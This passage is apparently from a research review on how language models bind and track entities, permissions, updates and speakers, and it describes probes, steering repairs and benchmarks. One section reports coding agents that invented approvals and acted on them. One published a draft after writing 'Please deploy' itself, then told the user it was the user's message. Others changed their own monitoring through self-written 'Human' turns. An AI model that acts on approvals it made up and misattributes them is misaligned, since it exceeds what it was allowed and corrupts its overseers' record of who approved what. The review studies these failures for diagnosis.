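Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average (interval 6.6 to 28.0), though the first three models account for four fifths of the total gain. Random pushes of the same size repaired only 2 to 18% of errors, so the direction of the push matters, and the information the probe decodes can change the answer.

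The repair failed for different reasons in different models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a push towards the correct word repaired 94% of errors, so the repair failed mainly because the probe misread the pairing. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a push towards the correct word repaired only 18%, so pushing at that layer gave little control over the answer.

The repair also changes correct answers to wrong ones when the probe is wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B at first answered 32 of 100 questions correctly. The repair fixed about 21 of its 68 errors and spoiled about 12 of its correct answers. For an accurate model, the two effects nearly cancel out. Qwen2.5-14B made 11 errors in 100 questions, and the repair fixed about six of them but spoiled about five of the 89 correct answers.

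Ravulapalli and Chadha followed the repair through the training of Pythia-1.4B. After 8,000 training steps, pushing towards the correct word repaired 80% of errors, but pushing towards the probe's word repaired only 19%. By the end of training, at 143,000 steps, these rates had risen to 89% and 64%. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the gap between the rates means the probe misread at least 61% of the errors at 8,000 steps and at least 25% at the end. The model's answers therefore responded to the push well before the probe could supply good targets.

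A simpler repair inserts the probe's pairing into the text before the question. In *Legible Failures*, this raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while inserting a wrong pairing in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points. The repair also reduced OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 94% to 89%. Karim and colleagues instead repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 correct answers in 400 trials to 399. An assistant with an external record of permissions could restate the correct pairing without a probe. But restating it would help whether the model had lost the pairing or merely failed to use it, so this result doesn't show which fault occurred.

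### Why other repairs did worse

Two earlier attempts to correct errors by steering were much less successful. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models trivia questions and pushed the models' vectors along the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones. None of the six strengths they tried corrected any errors. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested two models on 400 short medical cases, 144 of them dangerous. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct missed 79 of the dangerous ones, although a probe could separate dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. The best of four methods corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss four of the 65 dangerous cases it had caught.

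*Legible Failures* replies that these experiments used other tasks, other places in the model and one fixed direction for every question, so their conclusions don't carry over to pairings given in the prompt. The paper did not test its own method on either task, and it accepts that the method might fail there.

The reply is convincing for the trivia questions. A single direction from "wrong" to "right" can't specify Paris for one question and Mozart for the next, and many of the answers may not have been stored in the models. The reply is less convincing for the medical cases, because every missed case needed the same correction, a warning of danger, which a single direction could in principle have supplied.

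The medical result is also less negative than it looks. Basu and colleagues counted warnings by searching for keywords. A better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, which suggests that about half of the 79 missed cases already contained a warning in other words. Their best method corrected 24% of the errors they counted, not far from the 29% that the repair in *Legible Failures* achieved on the closely related Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the choice of model may explain part of the apparent disagreement.

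### Longer tasks and changing pairings

These tests all used short answers and models that are small by current standards. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that a probe was right on 73% of the errors made by a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, but they did not release the code behind this figure. Their interest came partly from coding agents. In 27% of failed attempts to fix software, an agent opened a file it needed to change but never edited it. This looks like a failure to use available information, but they have not shown that it has the same cause as the errors on their word lists.

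The clearest limit on this finding involves pairings that a later instruction replaces or that hold only within a stated part of the text. *Legible Failures* tested both cases. When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the probe was right 31% and 28% of the time, respectively, which was close to guessing in those tests. Explaining in the prompt that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't help the model, whose accuracy was 22% with the explanation and 25% without it.

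Ravulapalli and Chadha found that after objects moved between boxes, probes could often read a box's original contents (54 to 87%) but rarely its current ones (0 to 29%). The current contents might still be readable elsewhere, since these probes read only the activations at the end of the question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that even Llama-3.1-70B does not store the contents of all the boxes in its vector at the final token. A monitor that reads only that vector could therefore miss a change of permission, or even steer the assistant back to the old permission.

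## Keeping track when permissions, owners and resources change

People change roles, access expires and files change hands, so an assistant must keep its record of who holds what up to date. This adds a difficulty, because the effect of one change can depend on earlier ones.

### Six changes to four permissions

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev start with the same permissions as before, and the assistant then receives six messages:

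1. Swap: Ana and Ben exchange everything they hold.
2. Transfer: everything Chloe holds passes to Dev.
3. Revoke: Dev loses deletion.
4. Grant: Chloe receives deletion.
5. Swap: Ben and Dev exchange everything they hold.
6. Transfer: everything Ana holds passes to Chloe.

| After step | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | payroll | deployment | spending | deletion |
| 1 | deployment | payroll | spending | deletion |
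| 2 | deployment | payroll | nothing | deletion, spending |
| 3 | deployment | payroll | nothing | spending |
| 4 | deployment | payroll | deletion | spending |
| 5 | deployment | spending | deletion | payroll |
| 6 | nothing | spending | deletion, deployment | payroll |
| 6, having missed step 1 | nothing | spending | deletion, payroll | deployment |

The last row shows the answer of someone who misses the first swap, between Ana and Ben, and applies the other five messages correctly. This person is right about Ana and Ben but gives Chloe and Dev each other's permissions. The answer looks like a binding error, but the person only missed a message and never confused two people.

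Missing the revocation in step 3 would be more dangerous. Dev would still have permission to delete records at the second swap and would pass it to Ben, though no message gave Ben that right. Missing the grant in step 4 would do less harm, because only Chloe's entry would be wrong. The swaps and transfers here carry earlier mistakes to new people because, unlike grants and revocations, they don't name the permission, so a reader must know who held what before to apply them.

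### Boxes whose contents change

Kim and Schuster turned this kind of problem into a test for language models in 2023. According to *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), the model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by 1 to 12 operations such as moving an apple from one box to another, and then has to state what each box contains. If no operation involves a box, copying the original description gives the right answer, so the test has to score those boxes separately.

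According to Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), Kim and Schuster found that models trained only on text failed their entity-tracking task, even with 175 billion parameters, and that GPT-3.5, which had also trained on a lot of code, was the first to succeed. Drożdż and Heilbron's paper, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, suggests that the early failures were due in large part to the task's program-like format. Drożdż and Heilbron instead wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked where an object ended up. A Pythia model with just 410 million parameters did about as well as people when it only had to give the right place a higher probability than a wrong one.

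Forty-eight people also read the stories. When they had to name the place themselves, they were right 87% of the time if there was one object that never moved, and 65% of the time if three objects moved among three places. Their accuracy did not reliably depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty. The comparison favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a model can draw on the whole text as it answers. Some of the human errors must also be lapses of attention, since people wrongly answered 13% of the questions that needed no tracking.

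Training on structured material such as code seems to help. To find out why, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared Llama-7B with three versions that had received further training. The attention step in a transformer runs as many parallel units, called heads. They found 72 heads in Llama-7B that could do the task as well as the whole model, where a guess would be right 14% of the time. They then tested the same 72 heads in the other three versions.

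| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small add-on weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Training on arithmetic improved a mechanism that already existed, and copying the heads' activity from the trained versions into Llama-7B improved that model too. But the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. The rest depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-trained models again, they found circuits of about 175 heads that included most of the original ones. The contents of the boxes never changed in these tests, so the study shows how training strengthens the lookup of fixed pairings. This may or may not extend to updates.

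### A revocation that reaches too far

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested models on text about boxes whose contents change. The models collect the relevant objects from the whole text at once, after the question names a box, rather than keeping a record of every box. In CodeLlama-13B, a probe at the end of the question predicted whether an object was in the named box with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for each mentioned object's location, regardless of which box the question named, were right less than 30% of the time.

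When an object is removed, the models mark it as removed without tying the mark to a particular box. This shortcut always works in the original task because no object appears in two boxes. The researchers therefore wrote 300 examples of each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

| Boxes | Equivalent for permissions | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
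|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when it is in Box 3 | Revoke from Ben a right that only Ana holds | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has one | Revoke from Ben a right that Ana also holds | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | Revoke a right from Ben, then grant it to Ana | 62% | 1% |

This is a binding failure, because the model links the removal to the object alone when it should link it to that object in one particular box. The case in the middle row is common in offices, where several people often hold the same permission. An assistant that failed this way would at least tend to refuse Ana something she is allowed to do. When the researchers erased the mark inside the model, the missing object came back in 59 to 74% of failures in the first two situations. It came back less often in the third, where the model also has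 to work out which operation came last.

### Following a long run of swaps

Tracking swaps takes more than collecting the right words, because each swap depends on the result of the earlier ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models on a million sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, asking for the arrangement after every shuffle. Each model learned one of two procedures that are faster than applying one shuffle per layer, which would take 100 layers for 100 shuffles.

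The *associative procedure* combines neighbouring shuffles before applying them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the payroll, deployment and spending permissions, and make four swaps: Ana with Ben, Ben with Chloe, Ana with Chloe, and Ana with Ben again.

- The first two swaps together give Ana what Ben had, Ben what Chloe had, and Chloe what Ana had.
- The last two swaps together happen to have the same effect.
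- Doing this twice gives Ana what Chloe had, Ben what Ana had, and Chloe what Ben had.

Ana therefore ends up with spending, Ben with payroll and Chloe with deployment. Each layer can double the number of shuffles combined so far, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles (2⁷ = 128).

The *parity-associative procedure* starts by ruling out half of the possible arrangements. Three permissions can go to three people in six ways. An even number of swaps can produce only three of these, and an odd number only the other three, so three remain possible after four swaps. In its early layers, a model using this procedure works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. It then combines shuffles to find the right arrangement among those that remain.

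Li and colleagues used probes and interchange interventions to tell the procedures apart. In some models, a probe could read from the early layers whether the total was odd or even, while in others it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. In both groups, the length of the sequence segments that a model had finished combining grew exponentially from layer to layer. Li and colleagues note that other procedures could produce the same results. Models with the associative procedure generally generalized better to sequences longer than those in training. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which procedure a model learned.

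They do not establish whether models use either procedure for ordinary language. The boxes study found no such layer-by-layer combination in the models it examined. This may be because each operation named its object, so collecting words could work as a strategy.

An update can also point to another entry, as in "Dev gets whatever Chloe has". Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs with 16 such lines. Each line set a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and a final line asked for one variable's value. Finding it took up to four steps. The model learned in three stages:

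| Training steps | What the model did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | named digits more or less at random | about 12% |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | mostly gave the digit from the first or second line | up to 56% |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | followed the chain of variables | over 99.9% |

The shortcut in the middle stage often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program, so a model can score 56% without binding any variables to values. The finished model still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line and overrode it otherwise.

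### Old values crowding out the latest one

The simplest update replaces one value with another, so the most recent update gives the current value. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this with a stream of updates to 46 keys, which were categories such as "visual art" or "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn, mixed in with updates to the other keys. The model then had to give the latest value of every key.

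Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero. Among open models, size predicted how well a model held up, but context window length did not.

A longer stream also means more text, so Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost perfect with two keys to below 5% with all 46, a drop that the length of the text cannot explain.

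Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key, although values that had never appeared became common under the heaviest load. An out-of-date answer differs from a swap because it gives the right person something that person used to have. For permissions, the two can look the same. After step 5 in the worked example, Dev can read payroll and Ben no longer can. An assistant that says Ben can read payroll may have confused the two people or missed the latest change. A test can separate these faults only if no value passes from one person to another.

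Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Context Changes* and call the out-of-date answer a *stale binding*. When they repeatedly overwrote one variable, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value of that variable in 331 of its 333 errors. In conversations about preferences, however, it also gave values of the wrong variable. When the latest update to the right variable was far back and the conversation had just mentioned another variable, stale answers and wrong-variable answers each made up about 16% of replies.

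Their explanation is that several old values can together outweigh the current one. In a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention, suppose the current value gets *a* times as much attention as each of *k* old ones. The probability of the right answer is then

P(current) = a / (a + k)

With *a* = 5, this is 83% with one old value, 50% with five and 7% with 64. The current value would still be the most likely single answer in each case, so a model that always picks the top answer would give an old value only if something else made that value more likely. A reminder of the old value can do this. Qwen's rate of stale answers rose from 15% to 37% when the same messages were reordered so that a remark explicitly describing an old preference as past came closer to the question. GPT-4o gave no stale answers in either order.

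When Qwen made such errors, a probe gave the current value an average probability of 85%, whereas the results for overwritten pairings in Pythia-1.4B were close to guessing. Whether a model retains an update internally therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, old values disrupted recall of new ones more than new values disrupted recall of old ones. People usually show the reverse pattern when they learn pairs of words. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

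Wang and Sun inserted an instruction late in the stream to disregard all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors now clustered on the values just before the instruction. A fake exchange worked better, in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user started a new task with the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. But the break works by making the model give less weight to everything before it. That would be risky for permissions, because if Dev's access was set last year and never changed, the only record of it comes before the break.

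### What each person has been told

Colleagues do not all learn of a change at the same time. If Ana moves a file while Ben is away, the assistant has to remember both where the file is and where Ben thinks it is. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this problem in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, Bob might fill one opaque container with beer while Carla fills another with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Bob's belief about Carla's container should be "unknown".

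They found that the models rely on a *lookback*, in which the model copies one piece of information to two places so that it can later find its way from one to the other. The copy at the earlier word is the *address*, and next to it is the *payload*, the information worth retrieving. The copy at the later word is the *pointer*. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. For a question about Carla's own container, the steps are:

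1. The model labels each character, container and drink by order of mention, so Carla, her container and coffee are each "second" of their kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of Carla and her container as an address, with coffee's own label as the payload.
3. The question supplies pointers to Carla and the container, which match that address and retrieve the label "second drink".
4. This label serves as a new pointer, which leads back to the word "coffee" itself.

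The best evidence comes from an interchange intervention in Llama-3-70B-Instruct that used two stories. The right answer was coffee in one story, where it was the second drink, and tea in the other, where it was the first. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so the vector held the drink itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, so at that stage the vector held only a pointer to the first drink.

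If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another label that links Bob to Carla. It uses this label to fetch what Carla did and add it to what Bob knows. An assistant needs the same step to work out that Ben, who was copied on Ana's message, now knows where the file is.

The same mechanism appeared in two other models and on a second set of stories. But the study covered only two-character stories for which the model had answered correctly, so it explains how belief tracking succeeds and does not measure how often it fails. If the lookup at step 3 failed, the model could credit Bob with something only Carla knows, which would be a binding error about knowledge.

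### Does writing out the table help?

A model that writes down the state after each update doesn't have to reconstruct it from the whole history. According to the boxes study, this should help because the marks tying a removal to its box fade as more operations follow. Early results were mixed. In tests that ended in May 2025, Wang and Sun found that written reasoning improved accuracy in only one of four pairs of models. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave outdated answers to 32 of 36 questions after 256 old values, even with brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right.

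Recent models also handle fairly short sequences of realistic changes. Guo and colleagues wrote 24 purchasing and scheduling problems in which the constraints change. Four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 trials. The remaining trials ended in invalid, failed or cut-off replies rather than poor decisions.

Long runs of swaps are still hard. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on four versions of the same histories. In terms of permissions and budgets, the updates were like these:

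- repeating a value that never changes
- setting a new value, such as "Ben's limit is now 500"
- changing a value relative to itself, such as "raise Ben's limit by 100"
- swapping two people's values

All four models did well on the first two versions. On the other two, they fell to chance once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The versions had the same number of variables and the same positions for the updates, so the kind of update must explain most of the difference. A reader needs only the latest statement about Ben's limit when each update gives the new value, but needs the whole history when updates are relative.

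Guo and colleagues got a similar result with warehouse and software-release logs, in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 places. After reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly said what was in a given place in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Nine of Opus's replies reached the length limit. When the researchers gave them the final table instead of the log, both models answered all 40 questions correctly, so their difficulty was in working out the table from the log.

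A very low error rate is enough to cause this. If a model updated its table 2,048 times and made a mistake that affected the answer once every 1,400 updates on average, it would finish with the right answer only about 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Writing out the table means the model doesn't have to remember old values, but it does have to copy them without mistakes. This works for dozens of changes but not reliably for thousands.

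Delayed changes are also harder to track. In 17 logs where an operation took effect only after a later line confirmed it, Opus was right 12 times, compared with 16 when each effect appeared in the log as it happened. Access requests that wait for a manager's approval are delayed in the same way.

Ordinary software can replay such a log without errors, and Guo and colleagues used this method to check the right answers. An agent that can run code could do the same with a log in a fixed format. But if the change arrives as a message that Dev is covering for Chloe this week, the model still has to work out which of Chloe's permissions to transfer to Dev and when to transfer them back.

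## Mistaking who said what

An assistant should accept a message that transfers Chloe's permissions to Dev only if whoever wrote it had the right to send it. The assistant therefore has to track who said what as well as who has which permissions. Even an assistant that works for one person can confuse the speakers, because it may mistake its own words for that person's.

### Consent that nobody gave

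Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For months, the engineer Gareth Dwyer had let it run commands without asking permission. In late January 2026, it began to give itself instructions. Dwyer (2026) describes two examples in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*.

In the first example, Dwyer asked for a preview of a draft article and a list of its five worst errors. Claude found five, then wrote that they were all intentional and added "Please deploy". It then published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second example, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try the missing routes again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing that this was enough and adding, "I'll check Skyscanner manually".

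Dwyer undid the damage easily, but other users' cases involved riskier actions. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected some of them in April. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a costly AI chip, and then claimed the user had given this instruction. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?", meaning whether to save its changes to the project's history, and treated the question as answered. According to the user who shared the conversation, several background commands finished just after the question, and Claude then wrote a reply in the user's name telling itself to go ahead.

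Young reports a similar case in *Edward James Young's Shortform*, a collection of short posts. Young and a colleague left Claude Code to check on training runs at intervals. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message headed "Human" with instructions to change how it monitored the runs, then followed them. They saw this with two versions of the model, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

These cases combine two errors. Claude first invented an instruction when it wrote "Please deploy". Inventing an instruction is not a binding error. Claude later credited the sentence to Dwyer, which is a swap, because the sentence was in the conversation but Claude had written it. The invention alone would have meant that Claude acted without permission. The swap also made the record of who had approved the action wrong.

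One reply to Young describes a case that ended differently. After a background agent finished, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" in answer to its own question and started to act on it. The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that, and Claude agreed and dropped the matter. But since the user had pointed out the mistake, the case doesn't show that Claude could have identified the speaker unaided.

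Nobody knows how often any of this happens, because the reports come from users who noticed a problem and nobody has counted the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not for months, and suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, so chat formats use special tokens to show where one speaker stops and another starts. The harness puts one marker before each message to give its *role* and another after it. The usual roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Training teaches the model to produce the closing marker at the end of its turn. The software then stops generating text and waits for the person to reply.

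Roles also affect how much weight an instruction should get. Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the company that runs the application. If the two conflict, the company's instructions take priority.

In Anthropic's older format, according to its documentation, developers sent a single string of text in which the words "Human" and "Assistant" introduced the turns. They now send a list of messages, each with separate fields for role and content. The invented messages in Young's report carried the old label, which could be a trace of the older format or just a common way to write dialogue.

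The markers are necessary because a model trained only to predict text can continue either side of a conversation. In the discussion of Young's report, one reader points out that without them, such a model receives an unbroken run of text and may well write the user's next line. Further training gives the model a tendency to keep to the assistant's side, but no fixed rule makes it do so.

### Misfiled or made up

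Dwyer first blamed the harness, suggesting that Claude Code had labelled the model's internal reasoning as coming from the user. In that case, the binding error would be in ordinary software, and the model's statement "that was your message" would accurately describe the input it had received.

The other possibility is that the harness labelled everything correctly and the model made the mistake. It wrote what the user might say next instead of ending its turn, and later mistook those words for the user's own.

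Some details of the reports favour the second explanation. The message about flights thanks the assistant and says what the user will do next, which a model does not normally do when reasoning about its own task. In the exchange posted in reply to Young, Claude Code marked the invented approval with its symbol for Claude's output, not the one for typed input. So the program had recorded the speaker correctly at that point, though it could still have changed the label when it sent the conversation back to the model.

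After Dwyer's April post, readers reported similar errors in other interfaces and models, including the ChatGPT website. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, asked in the forum complaint *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that the agent treat apparent user messages inside summaries, logs and tool output as plain text. A fault in Claude Code cannot explain errors in other products, but similar errors can have different causes, so such a fault could still explain Dwyer's case.

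Anthropic's release notes for June 2026 describe a fault in which its Claude Code harness treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Anthropic says that after the fix, these messages could no longer approve a pending action. The harness clearly mislabelled the messages, although they came from other programs rather than from Claude.

The second change is closer to the reported cases. Anthropic (2026) reports in its notes for 8 July that notifications about background tasks now make clear that no person has typed anything, so that Claude does not act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Neither entry names Dwyer's case, but the July entry closely matches the case about committing progress, in which background commands finished while Claude was waiting for an answer. This suggests that the harness and the model can both contribute. The harness delivers a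 notification when a reply from the user is due, and the model supplies the missing reply itself. This explanation fits the typo case less well, because Dwyer mentions no notification there, only a suspicion that Claude had begun to use more helper agents.

A fault in the harness can easily look like a fault in the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarises Anthropic's investigation of two months of complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Three faults in the harness were the cause. One, introduced on 26 March, kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. This fault came too late to explain what Dwyer saw in January.

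Dwyer also notes that the mix-ups seem to happen when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. This fits a fault in the model, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that information about position became less precise as they added filler. But the length of the conversation could matter for other reasons. A long conversation has more turns in which something can go wrong and more background tasks to interrupt it. Claude Code also summarises long conversations to save space, and a summary may not preserve who said what.

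The most useful evidence for whether the harness or the model made the error would be the exact sequence of tokens sent to the model after the invented line appeared, including the role markers. Screenshots cannot settle this because they show only what the interface displayed. If the line was in a user turn, the harness mislabeled it. If it was in the assistant's turn and the model still attributed it to the user, the model made the error.

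Researchers could then replay the same conversation to the model a few hundred times without Claude Code and count how often it invented a reply. This would give a rate, which the user reports cannot. They could also remove the notification, shorten the conversation or change the model, one at a time, to find out which of these matters. They should also ask the model "Who wrote this line?" without hinting at the answer.

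### Label and style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in 2026 that models judge who is speaking more by the style of a passage than by its label, so a model could mistake other text for a user's request if it sounds like one.

Other work shows that models treat the two sides of a conversation differently. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 26 commercial and 26 open models rely more on information from the user or from their own earlier replies. The commercial models favoured the user to varying degrees. Open models trained to follow instructions also clearly favoured the user, while open reasoning models did so only weakly.

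Pan and colleagues then trained models in different ways to find the source of this bias. Training on human preferences made models favour the user more, and training on written reasoning made them favour the user less. Training aimed directly at the bias could shift it in either direction, and the change carried over to other kinds of conversation.

A model that favours the user must be able to tell the user's statements from its own, but it could use either the label or the style to do so, because they agree in ordinary conversations. The two findings are therefore compatible. If such a model mistakes its own idea for the user's, it will probably also give that idea more weight.

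### One role for everybody

The formats described so far are designed for one person and one assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* traces this design to older conversational systems, which had a single user. Standard chat templates still put all human input under one "user" role, and training teaches the model to reply to that user. Preference training usually combines people's judgements into a single score, so it does not teach the model to distinguish between different people's aims.

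If Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev share an assistant, messages from all four normally arrive under the same marker. The harness can write each sender's name before the message, but the name is also ordinary text. If Ben pastes in an old message from Dev, Dev's name appears under the same marker as it would if Dev had just written, and the assistant has to work out from context that Ben sent it.

The user role can also contain text that no person wrote. In November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that text an add-on attaches to a prompt stays in the user's turn. The "user" label in a chat format therefore means roughly "input from this side of the conversation", which is not enough to identify a principal.

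### Three voices and an assistant

In a spoken conversation, messages may have no account name attached, so the assistant has to recognise the speaker by voice. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan et al., 2026) tested 12 voice agents on this. Each agent joined three simulated people in conversation. A language model wrote the conversations, and the synthetic voices were easy to tell apart. The benchmark contains 927 tasks in two settings, a discussion and a game.

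In one example discussion, Karen says Africa has the most countries of any continent, and Mia says Europe does. An agent that answers "It's Africa, so Mia is correct" gets the fact right but swaps the speakers.

Some tasks are direct questions about who said something. Every name comes up at least once in the conversation, so a listener can work out which voice belongs to whom. To ensure that the words alone were not enough to find the answer, the researchers kept only questions that a language model could answer from a transcript with speakers' names but not from one without them. Guessing among the three people would be right 33% of the time.

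In the game, two teams each have a leader and a follower. Whenever a leader speaks, the other team's follower has to respond, for example with a random word. The agent is one of the followers, so it must decide from the last speaker's identity whether to speak or stay silent, and each choice is correct half the time. The table shows the scores of seven of the voice agents, and of Gemini-3.1-Pro when it received a written transcript.

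| System | Input | Named the right speaker | Spoke or stayed silent correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | text without speaker labels | 27% | 49% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | text with anonymous speaker labels | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | audio | 78% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Omni | audio | 36% | 53% |
| Covo-Audio | live audio | 37% | 49% |
| Ultravox | live audio | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-Realtime | live audio | 17% | 48% |
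| Gemini-2.5 Live | live audio | 12% | 48% |
| Gemini-3.1 Live | live audio | 6% | 53% |

The labels in the second row were only "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on, so the model still had to work out the names. It nearly always succeeded, which suggests that the reasoning was easy once it knew which turns came from the same person. The gap between the first two rows is large partly because the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without labels.

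Most of the live agents scored below chance, so swapping one person for another cannot explain all of their errors. An agent that always named one of the three people at random would score 33%. Gemini-3.1 Live scored 6%, which is about what it would get by naming someone at random on one question in six and giving no name on the rest. Many of its replies were probably not names. Moshi and Freeze-Omni both scored 0% and mostly produced generic remarks of the kind listeners make to show they are paying attention.

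In the game, every voice agent scored close to 50%. Shih and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't tell from the audio who was speaking, since the text model with labels did the same task easily. That is probably the main reason, but Gemini-3.1-Pro could often name speakers from audio in the discussions and still did no better than chance in the game, possibly because a turn in the game can be a single word, which provides little audio for identifying the speaker.

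When one person explained the game and played it alone with the agent, GPT-Realtime chose correctly 76% of the time and Gemini-2.5 Live 68%, so the rules were not the obstacle. Telling agents that there might be several speakers barely changed how well they understood the discussions. GPT-Realtime's score across all the questions rose from 14% to 16%, and Ultravox's fell from 21% to 19%.

A wrong attribution can also be hard to notice, because the text model could often give a plausible reply without knowing who had said what. When somebody asked the agent to settle the discussion, the model's reply was acceptable 75% of the time without speaker labels and 89% of the time with them. Real meetings would probably be harder than these tests, because the test recordings had no background noise or overlapping speech. In a standard collection of recorded meetings, people talk over each other about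 a quarter of the time.

### Errors in groups

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* gathers attribution errors from a wider range of settings. The review covers 58 studies published between 2023 and September 2026 and identifies 118 distinct risks, 94 of them supported by the studies' own data. It includes only studies that reported a risk, so these numbers don't measure how often assistants make such errors.

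In some errors, assistants confused one person with another. They credited statements to the wrong participant, and some shared assistants used one person's history to personalise replies to another, which is as much a problem of stored memory as of conversation. Other errors are closer to merging, where the assistant treated the beliefs and vocabulary of several people as one person's. The review also describes models trained on two-person dialogues that drifted from their assigned role or opinion in longer group exchanges.

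Assistants also mistook who was being spoken to. They confused the person who should receive a reply with people who were only listening, or answered remarks that one person had made to another. An assistant can make this mistake even if it identifies every speaker correctly, because knowing who sent a message doesn't show whom it was meant for.

The most serious errors in the review happened when an assistant mistook a nearby person, or someone with a similar voice, for its main user. That person could then change a request already under way or get access to information meant for the user.

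## One assistant serving several people with different authority

An assistant that knows who wrote each message must still work out what each writer is entitled to. Muses-Bench tests this in simulated workplaces where people differ in rank, in what they may see and in when they can meet. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* introduced the benchmark in April 2026 and by November had results for 26 models. The scores alone don't show whether a model confused two people, judged badly or made a slip. The control experiments are more useful for distinguishing these errors, because several keep the task the same but remove the other people.

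### What the assistant should maximise

Suppose the assistant serves *n* people. Person *i* has a utility U_i(y), which measures how well a response *y* meets that person's wishes, and a level of authority p_i, which determines a weight w_i. Each person may also have a private context C_i, such as a calendar, that the assistant learns about only if the person shares it. In simplified form, the assistant should choose the response that maximises

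w₁U₁(y) + w₂U₂(y) + … + wₙUₙ(y)

The assistant must serve people with different authority using the information they have shared, without telling anyone something they aren't allowed to know. Every symbol has a subscript for the person it belongs to, and getting the subscripts right requires binding each symbol to the right person.

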